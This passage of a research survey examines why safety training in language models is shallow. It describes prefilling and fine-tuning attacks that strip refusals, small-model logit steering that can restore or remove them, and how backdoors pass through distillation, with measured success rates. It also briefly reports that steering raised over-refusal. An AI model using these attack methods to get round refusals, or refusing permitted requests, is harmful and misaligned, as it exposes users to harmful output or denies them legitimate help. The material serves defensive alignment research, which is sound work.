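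The opposite test started a safety-trained model on a harmful answer. Llama 2's chat model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after 5 harmful tokens and 57.0% after 40. The product rule for probabilities shows how a model can be safe on plain requests and still fail this test. For a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

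The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of the rest given that token. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never write this answer on its own, but someone who can supply the first token will get the rest of the answer 90% of the time.

An attacker needs control of the software that runs the model, or a service that offers this as a feature, to write the start of the model's answer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) placed the same guiding text in two positions across 32 open models. The text raised attack success by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points at the end of the user's prompt and by 34.6 to 41.4 points at the start of the model's response. Other attacks get the opening they need indirectly, by searching for a prompt that makes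 an agreeable first phrase likely or by sampling many answers until one does not start with a refusal.

The opening is also where harmful fine-tuning does most of its damage. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. They then tried a loss that scales down training at any position where the model has already moved toward the new answer. The scaling factor is:

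$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one. The factor starts at 1 for every token. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When a token becomes ten times as likely as before fine-tuning, the factor falls to about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. With this loss, the full attack produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%. When they fine-tuned the model on harmless mathematics problems, the constraint reduced its accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, though Gemma lost no accuracy on the same task. The method protects existing refusals from later training but does not make them deeper.

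### Why training changes the opening most

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations do not usually write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would write after a harmful start. Preference training does include harmful answers, but direct preference optimization scores each answer by its total probability, which the model can lower by making just the first few tokens less likely.

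Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the later tokens of a refusal contribute less to training because they are easier to predict. In supervised fine-tuning, the pressure on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If $p$ is 0.1 for the first word of a refusal and 0.95 for a later word, the pressure is 0.9 on the first and 0.05 on the later one. After "I cannot", even a model with no safety training can predict the rest of a refusal fairly easily.

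Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves later positions nearly unchanged if the model is almost certain of each later token. But in their measurements on Llama models, token probability rose sharply after the opening and leveled off at around 0.5, where the training pressure is still half its maximum. Their theorem therefore explains at most part of why training's effect is concentrated in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens receive training signal from many positions because they affect every later prediction.

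### Training a model to recover

If ordinary data never shows a model turning back, developers can write data that does. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama 2's chat model to refuse after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

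Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, and the resulting text is incoherent because it starts giving instructions and then refuses to. This is partly why such examples do not arise naturally. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$.

| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
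|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized prompt, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized prompt, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

These are large gains from so few examples, and the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, optimized prompts still worked nearly a fifth of the time. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the success rates count only the 5s, so they leave out milder failures. Qi and colleagues also warn that an adaptive attack might defeat the method.

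Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues, which teaches a model to recover when its answer starts with harmful text, works less well when the harmful text comes later. They let the model start with a refusal and then inserted a short piece of a harmful answer partway through. After ordinary refusal training, between 77% and 86% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the length of the insertion. Recovery training reduced this to between 18% and 34%, compared with between 4% and 21% when the harmful text came at the start, as it had in training. These results may slightly understate how well recovery training works, because Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in training, while Qi and colleagues varied the number.

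The paper's own method checks 32 positions in each refusal to find where an inserted harmful phrase is most likely to make the model abandon the refusal. It then trains the model to return to the refusal from that point. After this training, attacks that inserted harmful text mid-refusal succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, while the rate was still 7% to 21% for attacks that started the response with harmful text. The method also reduced the success rate of one kind of optimized prompt from 34.5% to 2.5%. That test compared it only with the original chat model, so it is unclear whether it would beat ordinary recovery training against such prompts.

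Like recovery examples, an easy-to-hard training order can strengthen the effect of safety training on later tokens. Kumar and colleagues, who found that this order made models safer on unfamiliar requests, measured how strongly training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with their method.

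A model can continue a harmful answer even while its hidden states clearly register the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of its answers, and found that the hidden states there separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers went on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites findings that refusal may depend on about 50 attention heads, the components that move information between positions, or even on a single neuron. A refusal that extends through a whole answer could therefore still be easy to disable from inside the model, which is one motive for training on hidden states.

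### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, which gives it many more tokens in which to recognize a harmful request. In Li and colleagues' ranking of 32 open models, the three safest were all reasoning models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The ranking used each model's worst result across the guiding-text attacks and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, so it did not favor reasoning models.

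It is hard to attribute the difference to reasoning itself, because the models also have different developers and safety training. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were consistently less safe than the models they started from. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) likewise reports that attacks have high success rates against reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 that do well on reasoning tests.

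Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point in a model's reasoning at which it becomes settled whether the model will refuse or comply. They picked requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, cut off its reasoning after each sentence, and had it finish ten times from each point. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In one example, two opening sentences had nearly the same meaning, but one treated a crime as a puzzle to work out and the other noted that someone was asking about it. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the model averaged 0.98 after the puzzle sentence and 0.00 after the other. A Qwen model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same sentences.

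For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually as the model reasoned. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its safety policy, whereas no safety training is documented for the distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student model the form of deliberation without its function. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the two models also differ in size and the comparison covers only 32 requests for each.

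Refusals can also fail at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. They trained the classifier only on final-token hidden states, so its predictions mid-reasoning are somewhat uncertain. Firmer evidence comes from an intervention in which disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they worked against refusal, brought attack success below 10%.

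Longer reasoning can even weaken refusals. Yin and colleagues saw more refusals when they cut the reasoning short, and *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that refusals became steadily more fragile under perturbation as models reasoned longer. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to depend on whether safety training covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

Reasoning models also remain vulnerable to forced starts. In Li and colleagues' tests, which included models with and without reasoning, guiding text at the start of the response multiplied attack success by 3.4 on average. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, it raised attack success from 0.6% to 96.5%. According to *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such attacks usually harm the reasoning more than the answer. A test that grades only the final answer can miss this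 harm.

Some developers now train the reasoning directly. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request and commits to a decision before it replies. The effect of the training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision still changes how safe the reply is, so the decision remains an obvious target, although the training also made the reply that follows harder to corrupt. Meta's method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) is closer to recovery training. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering safely and helpfully after its reasoning is given a deliberately flawed start. Meta reports that the model resisted jailbreaks better and over-refused less, and that these gains held when attackers repeatedly tried to override the reasoning.

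### What a weaker supervisor could label

The causes of these failures suggest where a less capable supervisor would struggle. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, could not read the encoded requests that GPT-4 could, so it could not have labeled them reliably for GPT-4's safety training. Its errors would also have been systematic, and a student model tends to copy systematic errors. Wei and colleagues similarly think that safety filters need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Having the student rewrite unusual requests in plain English for the supervisor might help, but only if it does so faithfully.

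A supervisor may also produce accurate labels while relying on a shallow rule. Llama 2's chat model opened 96.1% of its responses to Qi and colleagues' harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. A supervisor that used only the opening would label those responses almost perfectly. But it would also label as safe a response that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful instructions, and a student trained on its labels could learn the same rule.

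Recovery examples do not require a very capable supervisor. Someone has to identify harmful requests and provide a harmful answer and a refusal for each, and a program can then join each answer to its refusal. The main danger would be requests wrongly labeled as harmful, which would teach the student to break off good answers. A useful experiment would be to train the same student on weak and on correct labels, each with and without recovery examples, and compare the four models under forced starts and on harmless requests.

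## How small models can steer a large model's output

A weak supervisor can influence a stronger model without labeling training data. If a small model has learned to refuse harmful requests, software can use its next-token probabilities to adjust a large model's output during generation, without changing the large model's parameters. Researchers developed this technique to make large models more helpful and truthful without the expense of training them, and it later turned out to work for removing refusals too. The small models are weak supervisors in the narrow sense, except that they supply probabilities instead of labels. Most of them learned their behavior through ordinary training.

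### The steering formula

The method needs two versions of the small model, one from before the tuning and one from after it. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the large model gives to the next token $v$, and let $p^{+}(v)$ and $p^{-}(v)$ be the probabilities from the tuned and untuned small models. All three models read the same prompt and the same answer so far. The steered probability is:

$$\tilde{P}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(v) \left(\frac{p^{+}(v)}{p^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

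$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\alpha$, usually 1, sets the strength of the steering. The software adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits, then applies the softmax.

Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply:

| First word | Large model | Small model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Ratio | Steered |
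|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Complying | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The products $0.2 \times 4$ and $0.8 \times 0.25$ sum to 1, so $Z$ is 1. The steering multiplies the odds of a refusal by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. If the large model had given the refusing word a probability of only 0.02, the same ratios would have raised it to about 0.25, so the result still depends on the large model's original probabilities.

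Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by those of its untuned version removes what the small model already predicted before tuning, including many of its mistakes. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favored places, as the question required, but could not identify the right city. The large untuned model could identify the city but was liable to answer with a year. The ratio favored places over years without favoring the wrong city, so combining it with the large model's probabilities gave the right answer.

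### Why the ratio acts as a reward

In preference training on a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the reward for a complete answer $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each original probability by the exponential of its reward:

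$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ maximizes the objective.

If the small model reached this optimum, its log ratio reveals the reward:

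$$\log \frac{p^{+}(y \mid x)}{p^{-}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the ratio ranks answers exactly as the reward does. In the example, the two log ratios differ by about 2.8, so refusing earned about $2.8\beta$ more reward than complying. Replacing $\exp(r/\beta)$ with the ratio in the large model's own optimum gives the steering formula. In theory, steering therefore gives the same result as training the large model with the same reward and penalty. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 effectively halves the penalty.

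In practice, small models do not reach the optimum. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) notes that the log ratio recovers the reward only at an idealized optimum. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is optimal for some reward, but that reward may differ from the one its developers intended. If tuning never taught the small model to recognize harmful requests written in code, its two versions will assign similar probabilities to responses to such a request, and the ratio will not favor a refusal.

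The derivation also concerns complete answers, whereas the software chooses one token at a time. Mitchell and colleagues approximate it by rescaling the probabilities at each token. Suppose the large model gives the opening words A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the small models' ratio is 1 for both. After A, the large model gives 0.5 each to two continuations with ratios of 4 and 0.25. After B, every ratio is 1. Over complete answers, A has a weight of $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0.25) \approx 1.06$ and B has a weight of 0.5, so A should have a probability of 0.68. Rescaling at each token leaves it at 0.5, because the calculation for the first token doesn't include the ratios of later tokens.

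### Early results

Mitchell and colleagues used their method, emulated fine-tuning, to separate what models gain in pretraining from what they gain in fine-tuning. In the Llama and Falcon families, combining a large pretrained model with the tuned and untuned versions of a small one gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that fine-tuning the large model itself would have given. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the tuned model.

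A few months later, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks under the name proxy-tuning. They steered the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no chat or safety training, with the chat and pretrained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure (%) | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, steered | Large, directly tuned |
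|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Across these four measures and a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its chat version. It removed all of the toxicity but closed only about half of the gap in mathematics.

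On misleading questions, the steered model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ made a smaller steered model more truthful, but its answers were most informative at an $\alpha$ of only 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often, the same trade-off that over-refusal creates in safety training.

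Proxy-tuning requires the small and large models to use the same token vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes instead of tokens. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models could then steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the steered model consistently beat both the Llama model alone and the small tuned model.

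*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the log ratio to choose between pieces of text instead of changing token probabilities. The large model writes several possible continuations, the pair of small models scores each one, and the search keeps the best and continues from there. This works across vocabularies and does not require the large model's probabilities. The search raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, using small models that won only about 10% of their own comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. The comparisons tested general instruction following, not refusal.

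### Adding refusals to a larger model

Steering toward refusal has had mixed results. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tried to give the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the ability to recover from a harmful start to its answer. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to recover and blended its probabilities with the large model's. Weak blending did not transfer the ability, and strong blending caused over-refusal and made the large model worse at mathematics. Unlike proxy-tuning, the method did not divide by the probabilities of an untuned small model, so it transferred the small model's general limitations along with its safety behavior.

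The solution was to vary the blending according to how much the two models agreed. The small model proposes tokens, and the software tracks how many of them the combined model accepts. A low acceptance rate suggests that the small model is leaning towards refusal while the large one is leaning towards compliance, so the software allows more of the small model's tokens. When agreement is high, it relies mostly on the large model. With this change, the large model could recover and remained helpful on harmless requests.

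Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, used a safety-trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to guide the opening tokens of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the five had lost much of their safety through training in medicine, finance or mathematics. A judge model then chose the safest of three continuations. On plain harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

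On a collection of jailbreaks, however, the average rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0%. A small model can transfer only the refusal behavior it already has, and this one apparently rarely refused disguised requests. Over-refusal also transferred. In one test, the share of harmless requests that one Llama model refused rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

Most of the gain came from guiding the first three tokens, as one would expect if refusals depend on an answer's opening words. But when Chawla and colleagues guided the first six tokens of the mathematics model's answer, it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they had to extend the guidance to 20 tokens. When they used a small model without safety training as the guide, the refusal rate was about 25 points lower than with the safety-trained one, but still well above the guided model's starting level. Part of the improvement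 therefore came from generating several answers and selecting among them, not from the small model's safety training.

### Training the steered behavior into the large model

Steering at run time means running three models for every answer. An alternative is to use the small pair once, as a training signal for the large model. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a large model so that its own change matched the small pair's change. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the answer, the loss is:

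$$\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p^{+}(y \mid x)}{p^{-}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the large model before this training and $\pi$ is the model during it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the large model's log ratio is ten times the small pair's. On Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did better than the same model trained directly on human preferences, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Of the training experiments, this one comes closest to testing safety, but its win rates combine helpful and harmless behavior, so they do not show how well refusals transferred.

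Several methods from 2026 let the large model write its own answers and use the small pair to give feedback on them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair's log ratio at each token as a reward. The large model had 7 billion parameters and initially solved 56.7% of problems from a mathematics competition. Its teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning, solved 51.3%. Training the large model to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the difference between the teacher and the teacher's earlier version raised its score to 63.1%.

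In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead train the large model to reproduce the steered distribution, a form of logit distillation. Their 8-billion-parameter student improved from 17.0% to 51.8% on four mathematics tests. The 4-billion-parameter expert in the small pair scored 48.8%, and a student trained to imitate that expert directly scored 46.5%. So a student can learn from what a weak model gained in training without being limited to the weak model's performance.

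Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious method in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. They warn that a change that helped the small model may not help a stronger one, so their large model learns from a program that checks its answers, and the pair of small models only determines which parts of each update to enlarge. The method therefore works only where reliable checks exist. The large model reached its teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning.

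In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a large model without changing it. They train a small model to write parts of a shared chain of thought, and the large model continues the reasoning and gives the answer. On visual puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a 975-billion-parameter model from 78.1% to 81.6%.

The 2026 experiments cover mathematics, code, puzzles and similar tasks with checkable answers. Nobody seems to have used these methods to train refusals into a large model and then attacked it. Such a test could show whether the large model extends the small pair's refusals to disguised requests that the small models cannot read, or inherits the gaps in their refusals.

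### What steering shows about the depth of safety training

Steering can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues found that small unsafe models led large, safety-trained open models to comply with over 99% of harmful test questions.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a modest defense. They trained a Llama 2 chat model to make 200 known harmful answers less likely, which barely affected its accuracy in mathematics. All four attacks they tested then became less successful, and the success rate of one that only varies the sampling settings fell by 20% to 40%. Even a 40% reduction would leave a 99% success rate at about 59%.

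Steering leaves the large models' parameters unchanged, so the finding suggests that safety training had made harmful answers unlikely without removing the knowledge behind them. However, a compliance rate does not measure how much of an answer came from the large model and how much from the small ones.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They took pretrained Llama 2 models and changed only the final layer, which turns the last hidden state into token scores, so that the output imitated that of the chat versions. This completely reproduced the chat models' safety. The smaller model's rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to zero, the same rate as its chat version. The change recovered only 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness, so safety needed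 less change to the earlier layers than mathematics or truthfulness did.

Chen and colleagues also learned a simple rule for converting the small pretrained model's token scores into those of its chat version. Applied to the 13-billion-parameter model, the rule cut harmful answers from 80% to zero. But the test used plain harmful requests from the same collection as the training requests. The experiment therefore shows that a very small change can produce ordinary refusals, but not that those refusals withstand jailbreaks. The final layer also depends on the hidden states below it, and recognizing a harmful request may take the whole network. "Near the surface" can therefore describe only the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

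The steering result is much weaker evidence that refusal sits near the surface, because the same arithmetic can change any behavior on which the two small models differ. Liu and colleagues used it to raise a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 33.7% to 65.7%, and to make models mark their final answers with an unusual string of symbols more than 99% of the time. Few people would conclude from this that programming ability sits near the surface. A refusal reaches the output as a difference between token scores, however deep its source, and a large enough difference in the other direction can cancel it.

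The arithmetic also requires the large model's output probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but a company that sells access to a model can withhold them. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could apply the method only to multiple-choice questions. The 99% figure is therefore a good reason to worry about open models, but it does not measure how easily someone could break a commercial chatbot with prompts.

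Finally, the target models were not trained on labels from weak supervisors, so the result cannot show whether refusals learned from such labels are easier to steer away than refusals learned from correct ones.

A controlled experiment could address both questions. Researchers would train copies of one large model to refuse harmful requests, some on a weak supervisor's labels and some on correct labels. They would train other copies in a harmless habit, such as answering in a fixed format, until it was as reliable on ordinary prompts as the refusals. For each behavior, they would prepare two small models that differ in that behavior and measure how strongly the pair must steer the large model to undo it. Steering with another pair that differs in something irrelevant would show whether refusals break under just any disturbance.

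If overriding refusals took much weaker steering than overriding the harmless habit, that would be good evidence that safety in particular is shallow. If both took about the same amount of steering, the 99% result would mostly reflect the power of the method. Comparing the models trained on weak labels with those trained on correct labels would show whether weak supervision makes refusals easier to override.

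## How a teacher's backdoor reaches its student

Steering and distillation can both pass on whatever a small model learned in training, including behavior its developers may not know about. An attacker may have planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare string of letters. The model could still pass an ordinary safety test, because the test prompts would not contain the trigger. If developers then use it as a teacher, the student may acquire the backdoor too.

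Distillation comes in several forms, which differ in how much of the teacher the student can see:

| Channel | What the student receives |
|---|---|
| Labels | The teacher's choice among a few options |
| Sampled text | One token at each position, drawn from the teacher's next-token distribution |
| Next-token distributions | The teacher's probability for every possible token at each position |
| Hidden states | The vectors from which the teacher computes those probabilities |

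Developers mostly use distillation to make small models cheap to run, so most of these experiments use a teacher at least as large as the student. These experiments test ordinary distillation rather than weak supervision in the narrow sense. A few experiments use a smaller teacher.

### Labels alone

A weak supervisor normally gives its student only labels, which reveal less about the supervisor than any other channel. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model on labels from a backdoored weak supervisor, with no other access to that supervisor, and then tested the trigger on the student. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers.

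In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) trained a student on the predictions of a teacher that had an ordinary backdoor. The teacher classified 93.9% of normal images correctly but put 99.9% of triggered images into a class chosen by the attacker. The student trained only on images without the trigger, labeled by the teacher. It classified 94.4% of normal images correctly and put only 0.2% of triggered images into the attacker's class. The teacher had labeled the clean images more or less normally, so the student couldn't learn the backdoor from those labels.

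An attacker who controls the labels directly can do much better. Jha and colleagues calculated which labels to change so that training on clean images would alter a student in nearly the same way as training on triggered ones. Changing 1,000 of 50,000 labels gave the student a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. Relabeling random images of the attacked class took roughly ten times as many changes. The student never saw the trigger in training, so inspecting the training images would not have revealed the backdoor.

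*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the attack with 1,500 changed labels and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and it worked 99.7% of the time. When the trigger was a small patch, their attack worked 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original paper.

The attack's success also depends on the student. Jha and colleagues used labels designed for a small network to train only the last layer of a large pretrained vision model. The backdoor worked only about 40% of the time, even with 1,500 changed labels, but that rate is still far too high for a safety-critical system. This setup is the most like weak-to-strong training because the student is large and already pretrained.

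These results suggest that a weak supervisor with an ordinary backdoor would probably not pass it on by labeling prompts that lack the trigger. If some prompts do contain the trigger, the wrong labels are a systematic error tied to a visible feature, which a student could easily learn. A clean supervisor that mislabels every request framed as fiction would produce a similar error. Both predictions would be easy to test on language models by training students on labels from clean and backdoored supervisors, with and without triggered prompts in the data.

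### Sampled text and full distributions

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared students trained on the text of a teacher's answers with students trained to match its full next-token distributions. They first trained two teachers, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion, to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. The researchers then distilled the teachers into students of the same size or smaller, using 3,000 ordinary questions to which they had not added the trigger.

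The table gives the share of triggered requests that each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best:

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Students trained on the text of ordinary answers refused at most 3.0% of triggered requests with each of the four triggers. The same models had refused up to 6.0% before distillation, so there is no sign that the text carried the backdoor. Text made up only of number sequences did not carry it either. Students trained on distributions for ordinary answers acquired the backdoor to some degree with every trigger, but the trigger that worked best was unusual because it consisted of words common in the distillation data. With the other three,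 students refused 6.5% to 46.0% of triggered requests. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

The results depended heavily on how refusals were measured. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal, and by that measure one student refused 85.5% of the time. When Mansurov and colleagues instead searched for the exact sentence that the teachers had learned, they found it in none of the students' responses, because the students had learned to refuse in different words.

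A teacher's distributions can reveal more about a backdoor than its text does. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 questions contain a word that is part of the trigger, and this word raises the teacher's probability of starting with a refusal from 0.001% to 0.1%. If the teacher writes one answer to each question, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 answers starts with a refusal. The text used to train the student would then contain no trace of the backdoor, while the distributions would still show the hundredfold increase for all 300 questions.

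The difference is one of quantity, though. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution at some position and $p_S$ the student's. If the software draws each token $y$ from $p_T$, the average loss from training on text is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + H(p_T)$$

The KL divergence is the loss for matching distributions, and the entropy $H(p_T)$ does not depend on the student, so training on text and matching distributions push the student in the same direction on average. Text gives a much noisier signal, however. The near-zero figures for text may not hold for companies, which may distill on far more than 3,000 answers. Text would be safer if the software always picked the teacher's most likely token, because a small rise in the probability of refusing would then never appear in the text.

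### Why most backdoors do not survive

A student trained on its teacher's full output distributions often doesn't inherit the teacher's backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. They trained a student to match each teacher's distributions on Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions. The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 1.3% to 4.3% when it was absent.

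Five of the six backdoors were weak, since those teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests. But the sixth teacher complied with 93.3% and its student with 2.0%, so weak backdoors cannot be the whole explanation. De Muri and colleagues point to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers choose unusual words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and such words appeared in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. The distillation data therefore contained hardly any prompts on which the backdoor affected the teacher's output probabilities.

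Backdoors transferred much better when the trigger combined words that were common in the distillation data but seldom appeared together. Success rates in the students reached about 60%. The full trigger almost never appeared during distillation, so the teacher's answers looked normal, but each of the words slightly raised the probability of the planted behavior. The researchers removed every example containing any of the words, then gradually restored the examples. The backdoor transferred better as they restored more, and most of the effect came from examples with only one of the words.

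Some of the apparent transfer was really a general loss of safety. The following table gives the share of harmful requests with which three students complied:

| Teacher and student | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Qwen | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 20.7% | 21.1% |

The Qwen student had the highest success rate, but it had mostly just stopped refusing, which an ordinary safety test would reveal. The Mistral student complied equally often with and without the trigger. Only the Llama 2 student behaved like a typical backdoored model, which looks fairly safe until someone uses the trigger. The evidence of inheritance is clearer for a harmless backdoor that made the teacher answer in French. That teacher's students answered 49.7% to 68.6% of triggered prompts in French, and at most 3.3% of others.

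### Whether the student learned the same trigger

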